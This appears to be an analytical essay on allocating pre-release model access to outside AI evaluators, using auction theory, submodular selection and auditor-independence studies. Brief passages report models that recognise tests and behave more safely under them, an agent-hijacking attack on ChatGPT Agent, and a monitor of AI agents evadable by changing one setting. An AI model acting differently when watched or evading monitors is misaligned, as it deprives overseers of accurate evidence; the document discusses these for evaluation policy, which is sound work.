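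If the developer can see evidence of poverty, such as an organisation's accounts, the best rule in the paper favours applicants that are probably poor. This improves efficiency even though poor applicants' values are no higher on average, because the developer can help those with high values without offering as much to everyone else. That argument, too, depends on payments. If access is free and wealth is unrelated to public value, favouring poor evaluators does not change the expected total.

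### Dividing testing days

A price is harder to justify when the developer can divide access. In *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), Weitzman asked when a market matches a scarce good to people's needs better than equal rations do. In the model, the amount a person buys depends on need and income, which are unrelated. The ideal amount is what the person would buy if everyone had the same income, and the loss is the average squared distance from that ideal.

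Suppose evaluators share a pool of testing days, with an average of ten each. High-need evaluators should get 13 days and low-need ones 7. At the market price, rich evaluators buy four days more than the ideal and poor ones four days fewer:

| Evaluator | Ideal days | Days bought | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need, rich | 13 | 17 | 10 |
| High need, poor | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Low need, rich | 7 | 11 | 10 |
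| Low need, poor | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Everyone is four days from the ideal under the price and three days from it under equal shares, so equal shares are better. If income changed purchases by only two days, the price would be better. Weitzman's general condition is that the price is better when needs cause more of the variation in purchases than incomes do.

The condition is met when the correlation between purchases and needs is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the table it is 0.6, so pricing does worse than an equal split. For indivisible slots, pricing beats a lottery whenever the correlation is positive. The threshold is higher for days because an equal split gives everyone a moderate amount for certain, whereas a lottery for whole slots leaves most applicants with nothing. Weitzman's loss function also assumes that each additional unit of shortage does more harm than the last. Like the partial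 allocation mechanism, the model therefore fits computing budgets and staff support better than short access windows.

### Who benefits from the payments

So far the comparison has left out the money. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) includes it by assigning a weight to the allocator's revenue and a welfare weight to each applicant, which is the social value of an extra dollar in that applicant's hands. The allocator can't see individual welfare weights, so it has to guess them from visible labels, such as income bracket, and from what applicants would pay.

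They find two reasons to charge less than the market price. First, the label may identify a group that deserves help, and the allocator may be unable to give that group cash. If everyone in the group wants the good, the best rule gives the lowest-quality versions away free to those who would pay least, which also allows lower prices for the better ones. Second, low willingness to pay within a group may be a strong sign of need. A cheap option with some risk of missing out then attracts the needy, while those with more money pay for certainty.

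Giving the good free to everyone in a group is harder to justify. If willingness to pay is evenly spread from zero upwards and all applicants have the same welfare weight, a dollar must be worth at least twice as much to society in an applicant's hands as in the allocator's. If everyone would pay between 9 and 10, it need only be worth about 5% more, because a lottery loses little when applicants value the good almost equally. Where a free lottery is best, adding a small fee that everyone would pay makes it worse.

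Akbarpour and colleagues expect market prices to be best in many settings, especially when the recipients are corporations, because governments usually have better uses for the revenue than enriching firms. That reasoning depends on the seller being public. If an AI company sold slots and kept the money, the revenue might be worth almost nothing to the public. Charging would then be as wasteful for the public as requiring pointless paperwork, and the earlier results on ordeals would apply. If the revenue instead went into a fund for independent evaluation, the case for charging would be much stronger.

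This framework counts only the recipients' benefits and the revenue. An evaluation mostly benefits people other than the recipient of access, much as a vaccination benefits those whom the vaccinated person would otherwise have infected. *An Economic Framework for Vaccine Prioritization* (Akbarpour, Budish and colleagues, 2023) adds such benefits to the calculation, and including them can strengthen or weaken the case for charging a price.

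Office workers who knew their employers were about to call them back would have paid more for a vaccine. Vaccinating them also protected more people, so selling doses would have directed vaccines to them. Drivers who depended on ride-sharing for their whole income were more likely to keep working and spreading the virus than those who drove for extra money, but they could afford less. Free rationing would have been better in their case because they would have been priced out if doses were sold.

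Evaluators could resemble either group. A team that has just finished a new test for deception wants a slot more and would also make better use of it. But a team with the only good test for some danger and no sponsor can pay less, even though its work would be more useful.

The vaccine paper combines priorities and prices. A group whose visible traits indicate a very high public benefit gets the good first and for free, provided that revenue matters little. For other groups, the allocator uses prices only where giving the good to those who would pay more is also expected to produce more social value. A developer could therefore reserve a free slot for the one organisation with a laboratory that can check biological instructions, and still take bids in money or tokens from general-purpose testers.

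### What moves the correlation among evaluators

Bidding motives unrelated to an evaluation's public value weaken the correlation between bids and that value but don't reverse it. Suppose differences in public value account for a quarter of the variation in bids, and unrelated differences in budgets and publicity account for the rest. The correlation is √¼, or 0.5. If public value accounts for only 4% of the variation, the correlation is 0.2, and a price is still slightly better than a lottery. A price is worse than a lottery only if something raises bids among the evaluators that do less useful work.

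**Philanthropic budgets** could make bids a better or worse guide to an evaluation's public value. If funders are good judges, better groups have more money, and their bids partly reflect the funders' opinions. But funders also have favourite topics, and a new group may have strong tests before it has any sponsor. Some evaluators refuse money from developers on principle, which may make them more independent but leaves them with less to bid.

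Publicity probably weakens the correlation between willingness to pay and public value, and may reverse it among commercial firms. A vendor with many clients can earn more than a small research group by announcing that it tested a well-known model, even if it only ran public benchmarks. The effect would be smaller if clients could tell good evaluations from bad ones, because a careless vendor would then gain little from the announcement.

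Allocating access by price could be worse than a lottery if rival developers bid to get an early look at the model. Condorelli notes a similar problem in spectrum auctions, where established companies may bid high to keep competitors out, so governments often favour new entrants. A developer can exclude known rivals, but a consultancy that also advises one would be harder to spot. Such organisations would bid high because they planned to use the access to help a rival.

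The largest gap between private and public value comes from benefits that evaluators can't capture. If an evaluation prevents a disaster, the evaluator may get only a publication. This lowers all bids, but it doesn't necessarily change their order. Suppose A's work is worth 1,000 to the public and B's is worth 500. If each captures 1% of that value, A bids 10 and B bids 5, so A wins access. If B captures 5% while A still captures 1%, B bids 25 and wins instead.

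Evaluators could easily capture different shares of the public value of their work. A careful finding that a model lacks some dangerous ability attracts much less attention than an alarming result, though it may be just as useful to whoever decides on the release. An evaluator that is not allowed to publish, as in Transluce's work on OpenAI's internal-only models, captures even less of the value. Government institutes are a partial exception because their mandate is to protect the public, so an evaluation's value to them may be close to its public value. But they might not be free to bid for access.

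Prior screening also changes the correlation. Once a developer has excluded rivals and weak applicants, selecting by bid can no longer admit them by mistake, which removes some of the worst outcomes. But the remaining evaluators also differ less in public value, so σ is smaller and selecting by any index offers less improvement over a lottery.

### Measuring the correlation

None of these papers estimates the correlation between willingness to pay and public value for AI evaluators, and the access arrangements described earlier have produced no bids that could be used to estimate it. A developer would need to measure both for each evaluator.

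Researchers can measure willingness to pay without selling anything by running choice experiments, which ask people to choose among packages that differ in price and other features. Carlin, Dixon and colleagues (2022) did this early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign and found a median willingness to pay of about $50 for initial vaccination, only 2% of what standard estimates of the value of a life would imply. A similar study could ask evaluators to choose between a deep slot and a shallow one with a research grant attached. It would also have to record their budgets, to distinguish evaluators who can't afford to pay from those who aren't interested. The vaccine result shows how far stated values can fall below a benchmark, but choosing an allocation rule depends on whether the people who would have paid most were those whose vaccination did most good, which the result doesn't show.

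Public value is much harder to measure than willingness to pay. A developer could count the confirmed problems each evaluator found, weight them by severity, and record whether those findings changed the release. But this would give no credit for correctly ruling out a danger. A fairer test would hide known flaws in a model and record which evaluators find them and which report flaws that aren't there. Skill at finding planted flaws may not carry over to unknown ones, however.

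A developer that admits only the highest bidders never learns what the others would have found. If it instead held a lottery among qualified applicants and surveyed what each would have paid, it would get results from across the whole range of willingness to pay. If reviewers also scored every applicant before the draw, the same data would show how well merit scores predict public value.

The main obstacle to measuring how well willingness to pay tracks public value is the small number of evaluators. If a sample of ten gave an estimated correlation of 0.3 between the two, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8, too wide to tell whether allocating access by price would do serious harm or work very well. Researchers would need about 85 independent evaluations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.3 from zero. At three slots per release and eight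 releases a year, that would take about three and a half years, and longer in practice because repeated evaluations by the same few organisations are not independent.

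## Whether the best group is the group of the best evaluators

Even if a developer could measure the public value of every evaluation exactly, the three evaluators with the highest scores might not make the best group. The earlier examples added up the values of the chosen evaluators' work, which is right only if no two evaluators would find the same problem.

Suppose testing could reveal eleven risks in a new model, and four evaluators apply for three slots. A would find risks 1 to 6, B would find 1 to 5, C would find 7 to 9, and D would find 10 and 11.

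| Group | Sum of individual scores | Different risks found |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 14 | 9 |
| A, B, D | 13 | 8 |
| A, C, D | 11 | 11 |
| B, C, D | 10 | 10 |
| Average for a lottery | 12 | 9.5 |

A perfect merit ranking picks A, B and C, and an auction does too if evaluators that find more also bid more. B has no reason to bid less when A has a slot, since B can still announce that it tested the model. But A finds everything that B finds, so these three do slightly worse than a lottery. Replacing B with D, the weakest applicant, raises the group's total to eleven.

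### Diminishing returns and the greedy rule

Let *f*(*S*) be the number of different risks that a group *S* finds. If *T* is a smaller group within *S*, and *x* is an evaluator outside *S*, then

*f*(*S* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*S*) ≤ *f*(*T* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*T*).

An evaluator adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. For example, B adds five risks if nobody else has a slot and none if A has one. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular.

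The greedy rule fills one slot at a time, always with the evaluator that finds the most risks the group doesn't already cover. Here it picks A, which adds six risks, then C, which adds three, then D, which adds two. It doesn't always find the best group. Suppose there are two slots, K finds risks 1 to 3, L finds 4 to 6, and M, a generalist, finds 2 to 5. The greedy rule picks M first because M finds the most risks, and whichever evaluator it adds next, the pair finds five. K and L together find all six.

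Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*, showed how much the greedy rule can lose. Suppose there are three slots. Adding the best trio to the current group would close the gap between what the two groups find. Because returns diminish, at least one member of that trio would close at least a third of the gap alone, and the greedy rule picks someone at least as useful. Each pick therefore leaves at most two thirds of the remaining gap. After three picks at most 8/27 is left, so the greedy group finds at least 70% as much as the best one. With *k* slots the guaranteed share is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*k*, which falls towards 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as *k* grows.

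The survey chapter *Submodular Function Maximization* reports that, for several classes of submodular problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better result than greedy selection, which builds a group by repeatedly adding whichever member improves it most. That limit matters little here. A developer choosing three of ten applicants could compare all 120 possible groups, but would still have the harder task of learning what each evaluator would find.

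### Why a better individual score does not help

A better score may not fix the merit ranking. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015) prove in *Team Performance with Test Scores* that no score based on each candidate alone works reliably when a team's value is the number of different things its members contribute.

The proof uses evaluators whose findings overlap heavily. In an example with many fields of four risks each, every evaluator finds three of the four risks in one field. Three evaluators from the same field find four risks between them, while three from different fields find nine. For any scores the developer fixes in advance, there is a pool of applicants in which the three highest scorers share a field and three others would have found nine risks. With *k* slots, the two totals are *k* + 1 and *k*², so the loss grows with the number of slots. The greedy rule avoids this because it rescores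 the remaining applicants after each choice.

Individual scores can work if only the most serious finding matters, perhaps because one grave flaw is enough to stop a release. Suppose careful evaluators always find a flaw of severity 3, while inventive ones find a flaw of severity 10 a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing. The careful ones have the higher average, 3 against 2. But the worst flaw found by three careful evaluators has severity 3, while the worst found by three inventive ones working independently has an average severity of 4.9. Kleinberg and Raghu propose scoring each candidate by the expected best of *k* independent attempts, which favours the inventive evaluators here. A mixed group of two inventive evaluators and one careful one would do better still, averaging 5.5. The paper guarantees only that choosing a team by this score achieves at least about a thirtieth of the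 best possible result, whatever the team's size.

A lemma in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2014) implies that if a lottery gives every applicant the same chance *k*/*n* of a slot, the winners find on average at least *k*/*n* of what all *n* applicants would find together, or 30% for three slots and ten applicants. An accurate merit ranking guarantees a third of what the best trio would find, because the top scorer alone finds at least that much. The guarantees for the two rules are therefore close when evaluators' findings may overlap a great deal.

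### When evaluators describe their own coverage

To use the greedy rule, a developer has to know what each evaluator would find, and the evaluators know this best. Suppose B falsely claims that it would find risks 7 to 11. The rule picks A and then B, after which C and D seem to add nothing. If the developer chooses between them by coin toss, the group finds 8.5 risks on average, one fewer than under a lottery. If every evaluator claims it would find all eleven, the developer learns nothing from the claims and has to choose by lottery again.

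Paying evaluators for what they add does not solve this. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010) points out that, for a buyer with a fixed budget, a seller's contribution depends on whom the buyer has already chosen. If evaluator A would find six risks and B would find five of the same six, A adds six when the developer considers it first but only one after B, and B adds five when considered first but none after A. When the developer starts with the lowest bid relative to contribution, an evaluator may gain by understating its costs to be considered earlier.

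Checking bidders' claims helps more. *Combinatorial Auctions without Money* (2013) studies bidders who want bundles of goods, when the organiser can verify some of their claims. A greedy rule can then be truthful without payments, but no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more than half of the highest total value.

A developer could also ask evaluators about each other, using the method of Alon and colleagues, which splits applicants into groups at random. It could split ten applicants into two groups of five, ask one group what each member of the other would find, and choose all three evaluators from the group under review. The reviewers can't be chosen, so no evaluator can improve its own chances by lying. Each member of the best trio has an even chance of being in the group under review. If the reviewers answer accurately, the developer can on average get at least half of what the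 best trio would have found, by the same lemma as for the lottery.

Evaluators who end up in different groups could still have agreed before the split to praise each other. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule preventing every such coalition from gaining can guarantee at most *k*/(*n* − 1) of the best total when *n* applicants compete for *k* slots, even when a group's value is just the sum of its members' values. This limit is serious in a field as small as frontier evaluation. With ten applicants and three slots, it is a third, barely more than the 30% that a lottery guarantees.

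### When overlap is worth having

So far we have assumed that each evaluator finds every risk within its reach. Real tests miss some risks, so it is useful to have a second evaluator check for the same ones. If two evaluators each find a risk with probability 0.6 and their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one finds it with probability 0.84. A third such evaluator raises this to 0.94.

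The gain is smaller if the evaluators tend to miss the same flaws. If ρ is the correlation between their results, the chance that at least one of the two catches the flaw is

0.84 − 0.24ρ.

The chance is 0.72 at a correlation of 0.5 and falls to 0.6 at a correlation of 1, where the second evaluator adds nothing.

This can change who should get the third slot in the opening example. Suppose A and C are in, and every evaluator catches each risk within its reach with probability 0.6. D would add 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 risks on average. B would add the same number, 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2, if its errors were independent of A's. B would be the better choice if evaluators caught fewer than 60% of the risks within their reach, and D would be better if they caught more. In general, a second look is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) times as much as a first look at an equally serious risk, where *p* is the chance that one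 evaluator catches the risk. Duplication is therefore most useful when tests are unreliable and the two evaluators use different methods.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that agreement between independent parties strengthens confidence in a safety claim when they used different methods. Its report also suggests giving adversarial testers a list of known vulnerabilities so they don't waste effort finding them again. Sharing the list increases coverage but may steer evaluators towards the same ideas. A developer that wants an independent second evaluation should withhold the first evaluator's results until the second has finished.

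Overlap can also help estimate how many flaws both evaluators missed. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one evaluator finds twelve flaws, another finds ten, and eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found fourteen, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, but no such estimate is possible if the evaluators examine separate areas.

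### A few deep slots or many shallow ones

Staff time limits the total amount of access, so longer slots usually mean fewer evaluators. Suppose a developer can supervise twelve evaluator-weeks, as twelve slots of one week or three slots of four weeks. In one week, an evaluator has a 50% chance of catching an obvious flaw and no chance of catching a subtle one. In four weeks, the chances are 90% and 40%. If errors are independent, the results are:

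| | Chance of catching the obvious flaw | Chance of catching the subtle flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve slots of one week | 99.98% | 0% |
| Three slots of four weeks | 99.9% | 78% |

The probabilities are invented, but Charnock and colleagues likewise conclude that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. Short slots also lead teams to fall back on the same public benchmarks. This makes their errors more alike, so twelve such teams may find little more than two or three would.

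Deeper access has a similar advantage over wider access. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which testers who could alter a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning the model had missed. Apollo Research (2026) adds that some models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave more safely during tests. Such a model could mislead every black-box evaluator, so adding more of them would not help. Apollo argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access. Apollo would itself benefit from such access, but that does not affect whether its argument is sound.

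Many short slots are better than a few long ones when risks need different specialists. If the twelve one-week teams each covered a different danger, three long slots would leave nine dangers with no outside test. A developer could start with short slots in many areas and then give long ones to evaluators in the areas with worrying or unclear results. This takes longer than running all the slots at once, so the developer would have to open access earlier.

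### The leak risk of each added slot

Each additional evaluator also increases the risk that the model or its secrets will leak. If each evaluator independently has a 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three evaluators and 11% with twelve.

Each extra evaluator adds less benefit than the last but about the same leak risk, so adding another eventually does more harm than good. Suppose catching a flaw is worth 100 units and a leak does 500 units of harm. With a catch rate of 0.6 and independent errors, the first four evaluators add 60, 24, 9.6 and 3.8 units of benefit. Each also adds 5 units of expected harm from leaks, so the developer should stop at three.

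Two cases show how outside access can go wrong. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network (Hurel and colleagues). *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced that it would let a few companies test the model. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model partly from information that hackers had taken from another company. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

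The LLaMA researchers received the model itself, whereas most evaluators use a model that stays on the developer's servers. A hosted model is harder to steal, but someone who can only query it may still train an imitation on its answers. Hurel and colleagues treat stolen passwords and accounts left open too long as dangers at every depth of access. These dangers grow with the number of account holders, which favours a few deep slots. But a leak from a deep slot can do much more damage, since a tester with full white-box access may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

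An evaluator bears only a small part of this harm. The developer loses trade secrets, the public may face a dangerous model without safeguards, and other evaluators may lose access, as they did when Anthropic paused outside hacking tests. Neither a bid nor a count of risks found includes these losses, so the developer has to subtract them. Suppose D finds two risks worth 10 units each but has a 3% chance of causing a leak that would do 1,000 units of harm. D's slot then yields 20 units of value and 30 units of expected harm. The developer would do better to leave the slot empty, or to spend up to 20 units to make D's access safe.

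### One evaluator for each risk area

Developers already reduce duplication by giving evaluators separate areas, such as deception for Apollo and biology for SecureBio. If no risk belongs to two areas, the group's value is the sum of its value in each area, and ranking evaluators by merit works again within each area. In the opening example, A beats B for risks 1 to 6, and C and D have no competitors in their areas.

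With separate areas, applying for one also means giving up the chance at another. B can compete with A for the first area or apply for the third, but not both. It might still choose the third only because fewer evaluators want it, so the developer needs a minimum quality standard for every area.

Dangers that combine several areas are harder to cover this way. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined two security flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and evaluators who each knew one part might never have put them together. In such cases a group can be worth more than the sum of what its members would find separately, so returns no longer diminish and the greedy guarantee fails. Kleinberg and Raghu show that individual scores can fail badly here too. Including a generalist or letting evaluators share findings would cover some of these gaps.

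Specialisation also carries an industry-wide risk. Apollo Research argues that an outside group can gather rare expertise in scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend) and apply it for several developers. Each developer then doesn't need to build its own team. But if the same group tests every major model and its methods miss one kind of scheming, they may miss it in every model. A developer could reduce this risk by having a second evaluator with different methods retest one randomly chosen area at each release.

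## Who should do the assigning

The earlier examples assume that the developer wants the evaluations with the most public value. If it wants something else, an efficient rule only helps it get that more reliably.

Suppose A, B and C, the three best evaluators in the running example, publish whatever they find, and each one's report would do the developer 6 units of harm through delays and bad press. D to J are gentler and would do it no harm. Net of that harm, the developer values A at 4, B at 3 and C at 2, so if it ranks evaluators by its own scores, it picks D, E and F even when those scores are perfectly accurate. Their combined public value is 18, compared with 27 for A, B and C, and only slightly more than the 16.5 expected from a lottery.

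Developers have reasons to want flaws found. Fixing a flaw before launch is usually cheaper than dealing with an attack afterwards, and an evaluator's praise is of little use to them if nobody believes it. Developers' interests differ most from the public's over findings that would embarrass them or delay a launch.

### A game of renewal

An evaluator that already has a slot may soften its findings to keep it. Suppose the slot is worth *s* to the evaluator at each release, and it finds a serious problem with probability π. It can report the problem fully or play it down. Playing it down carries a penalty *c*, which reflects the evaluator's guilt and the risk that somebody exposes the omission. The developer renews the slot with probability *a* after a mild report and *b* after an alarming one. An evaluator that loses its slot never gets another.

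If the evaluator always reports fully, and β is again the weight it gives to the next release, the value of holding a slot is

*V* = *s* + β × ((1 − π)*a* + π*b*) × *V*.

Playing down one finding raises the chance of renewal from *b* to *a*, so it pays if

β(*a* − *b*)*V* > *c*.

With *s* = 10, π = 0.2, β = 0.9, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, *V* is about 36 and the left-hand side is about 16. The evaluator will report fully only if it would lose more than the value of one and a half slots by playing the problem down.

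A developer's threat to replace a candid evaluator is believable because the developer would gain by carrying it out. Suppose an alarming public report does the developer 20 units of harm, and replacing an evaluator takes staff time worth 3 units. If a candid evaluator produces such a report at one release in five, the developer loses an average of 4 units per release. Switching to an evaluator that plays problems down would avoid that loss, which on average outweighs the staff time by the next release. The threat is weaker against a group with rare skills, because the developer would lose more by replacing it.

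A developer can discourage criticism without making an explicit threat. It might drop a critical evaluator for an innocent reason, such as a change of research priorities, and other evaluators might still conclude that criticism is risky.

Readers also learn less from softened reports. Suppose a quarter of models have a serious problem, and evaluators find 80% of those problems. After a clean report from a candid evaluator, the chance that the model has a serious problem is 6%. If the evaluator plays down half of what it finds, the chance is 17%. If it plays down everything, the chance is 25%, the same as before the test.

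METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. That doesn't show that METR has softened its findings, and an evaluator trying to hide its bias would be unlikely to disclose a motive for it.

The inequality suggests two remedies. One is to make *a* equal to *b*, by giving someone else control over renewal or by setting fixed terms that nobody can renew. The other is to raise *c* by checking evaluators' work.

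### The developers' case

Developers say they need to choose the evaluators because of security, trade secrets and their knowledge of their own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) supports having evaluators work inside companies but accepts that they are likely to see sensitive information by accident. Sharing documents can also make them easier for a court to demand. If an evaluator leaks a secret, the developer bears most of the commercial loss, so it has a good reason to vet evaluators.

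A developer also knows where its systems might be weak, so it would know better than an outside body which skills an evaluator needs to test them. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting. METR said some of the vulnerabilities it found would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

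Developers can also choose evaluators well. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's embedded programme falls short of what the company promised, but calls its four assessors good picks and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

These arguments justify some of the control developers have over access, but not all of it. Security concerns justify rejecting an evaluator that can't protect a model, but not rejecting one for writing a critical report. A developer can use its knowledge of the model to advise on tests without choosing the testers. Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets no matter who chooses the evaluators, including company-managed devices, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor.

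### The critics' case

A developer that can't dictate an evaluator's conclusions can still influence them by limiting the evaluator's time, information or freedom to publish. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reported that it got four, although under the standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks changing this will take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

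A developer that controls what evaluators publish may not need to drop an unwelcome one. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR's later agreement with Anthropic lets it publish without approval. Evaluators can therefore get better terms by bargaining, but a small newcomer would have less leverage.

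The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September 2026, shortly after several chief executives had promised to embed evaluators. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out five minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, who should control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. Evaluators should have no other significant business with these companies and accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.
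- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak directly to company boards. Companies may redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security and privacy.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive such conclusions.
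- Evaluators should have access equal to that of senior employees who do similar work, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The ban on contingent payment rules out a bonus for a favourable report. Because it covers any "other reward", it could also rule out a renewed slot, but it is hard to enforce when nobody has openly offered the reward. The condition on retaliation addresses this more directly, though an outsider would struggle to tell retaliation from an ordinary decision to work with someone else. Companies still choose their own evaluators, within the limits the signatories set.

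The conditions could exclude Accenture, which has agreed to provide embedded evaluators to Anthropic while also promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. But strict rules would leave fewer candidates. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

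### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its embedded programme two months after the letter. Critics objected mainly that the company had kept control over what its assessors could learn. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of an assessor's team. It acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

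If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, even casually, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, Boise State Public Radio reported. This could discourage an employee from raising a concern that management has ignored. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

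The dispute intensified because OpenAI had fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said the company was quietly walking back Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier model assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

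The two sides disagree more about whether the terms are good enough than about what the terms are. Mother Jones also criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. Some variation makes sense, since a group studying a model's internals needs different tools from a group studying how staff respond to warnings. But when every agreement is different, outsiders can't tell whether a critic got worse terms because of its task or because of its last report.

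### Assigning auditors in Gujarat

Companies in many industries hire the people who inspect them, so there is some evidence about what happens when they lose that power. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

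The study covered 473 plants, about half of which got a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without announcing their visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

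Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. A striking share of the old system's readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit:

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for airborne particles | Auditors' reports | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
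| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the other plants they audited, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

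Average pollution at plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered utilities cut off for more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit, but for fewer than 10% of those just over it. Accurate reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. Likewise, an AI evaluator's accurate findings would not change what a developer did if they could not delay a release.

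### How much random assignment contributed

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together.

There is some separate evidence for the other parts of the new system. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Auditors whose readings had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Neither comparison was randomised, and the evidence for assignment alone is weaker still.

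Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the reform to depend on one another. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings. Repeat readings would deter little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. In the renewal game, assignment makes *a* equal to *b*, while repeat readings and pay for accuracy raise *c*.

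Italy provides a better test of assignment. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) studies a 2011 law under which the auditors of municipal budgets were drawn at random instead of chosen by mayors. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli could compare those that had switched with those still waiting. The share of auditors reappointed fell from 57% to 1%. Municipalities' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax.

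The effect was stronger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. Vannutelli treats this as suggestive evidence that the prospect of reappointment had made auditors lenient, as the renewal game predicts. But the reform also brought in many new auditors, and in small municipalities most of the improvement came where a new auditor had replaced an existing one.

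Random assignment may sacrifice expertise. The effects in Italy were larger when the assigned auditor had more expertise, which Vannutelli interprets as a possible trade-off between bias and information. For AI evaluators, this supports drawing at random from the qualified groups in each risk area rather than from everyone who applies.

The repeated readings would be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, but two competent AI evaluators can honestly reach different results. The planted flaws suggested earlier would give a clearer answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman that proposes something similar, in which a monitor's employer makes random changes and checks whether the monitor reports them.

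### Government approval and audit duties

Governments have already decided who may use some unreleased models. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of concerns about cyberattacks. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. A government could use the same power to assign access to evaluators instead of customers.

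A government doesn't lose sales when a launch is delayed, and it can check people's backgrounds more thoroughly than a company can, but its aims can differ from the public's. Hashim points out that officials were acting without defined standards for when a model is safe to release. The US National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model during a clash between the company and the White House, and an outside evaluator could lose a slot in the same way. Governments also run their own testing institutes, which would compete for any slots officials assigned.

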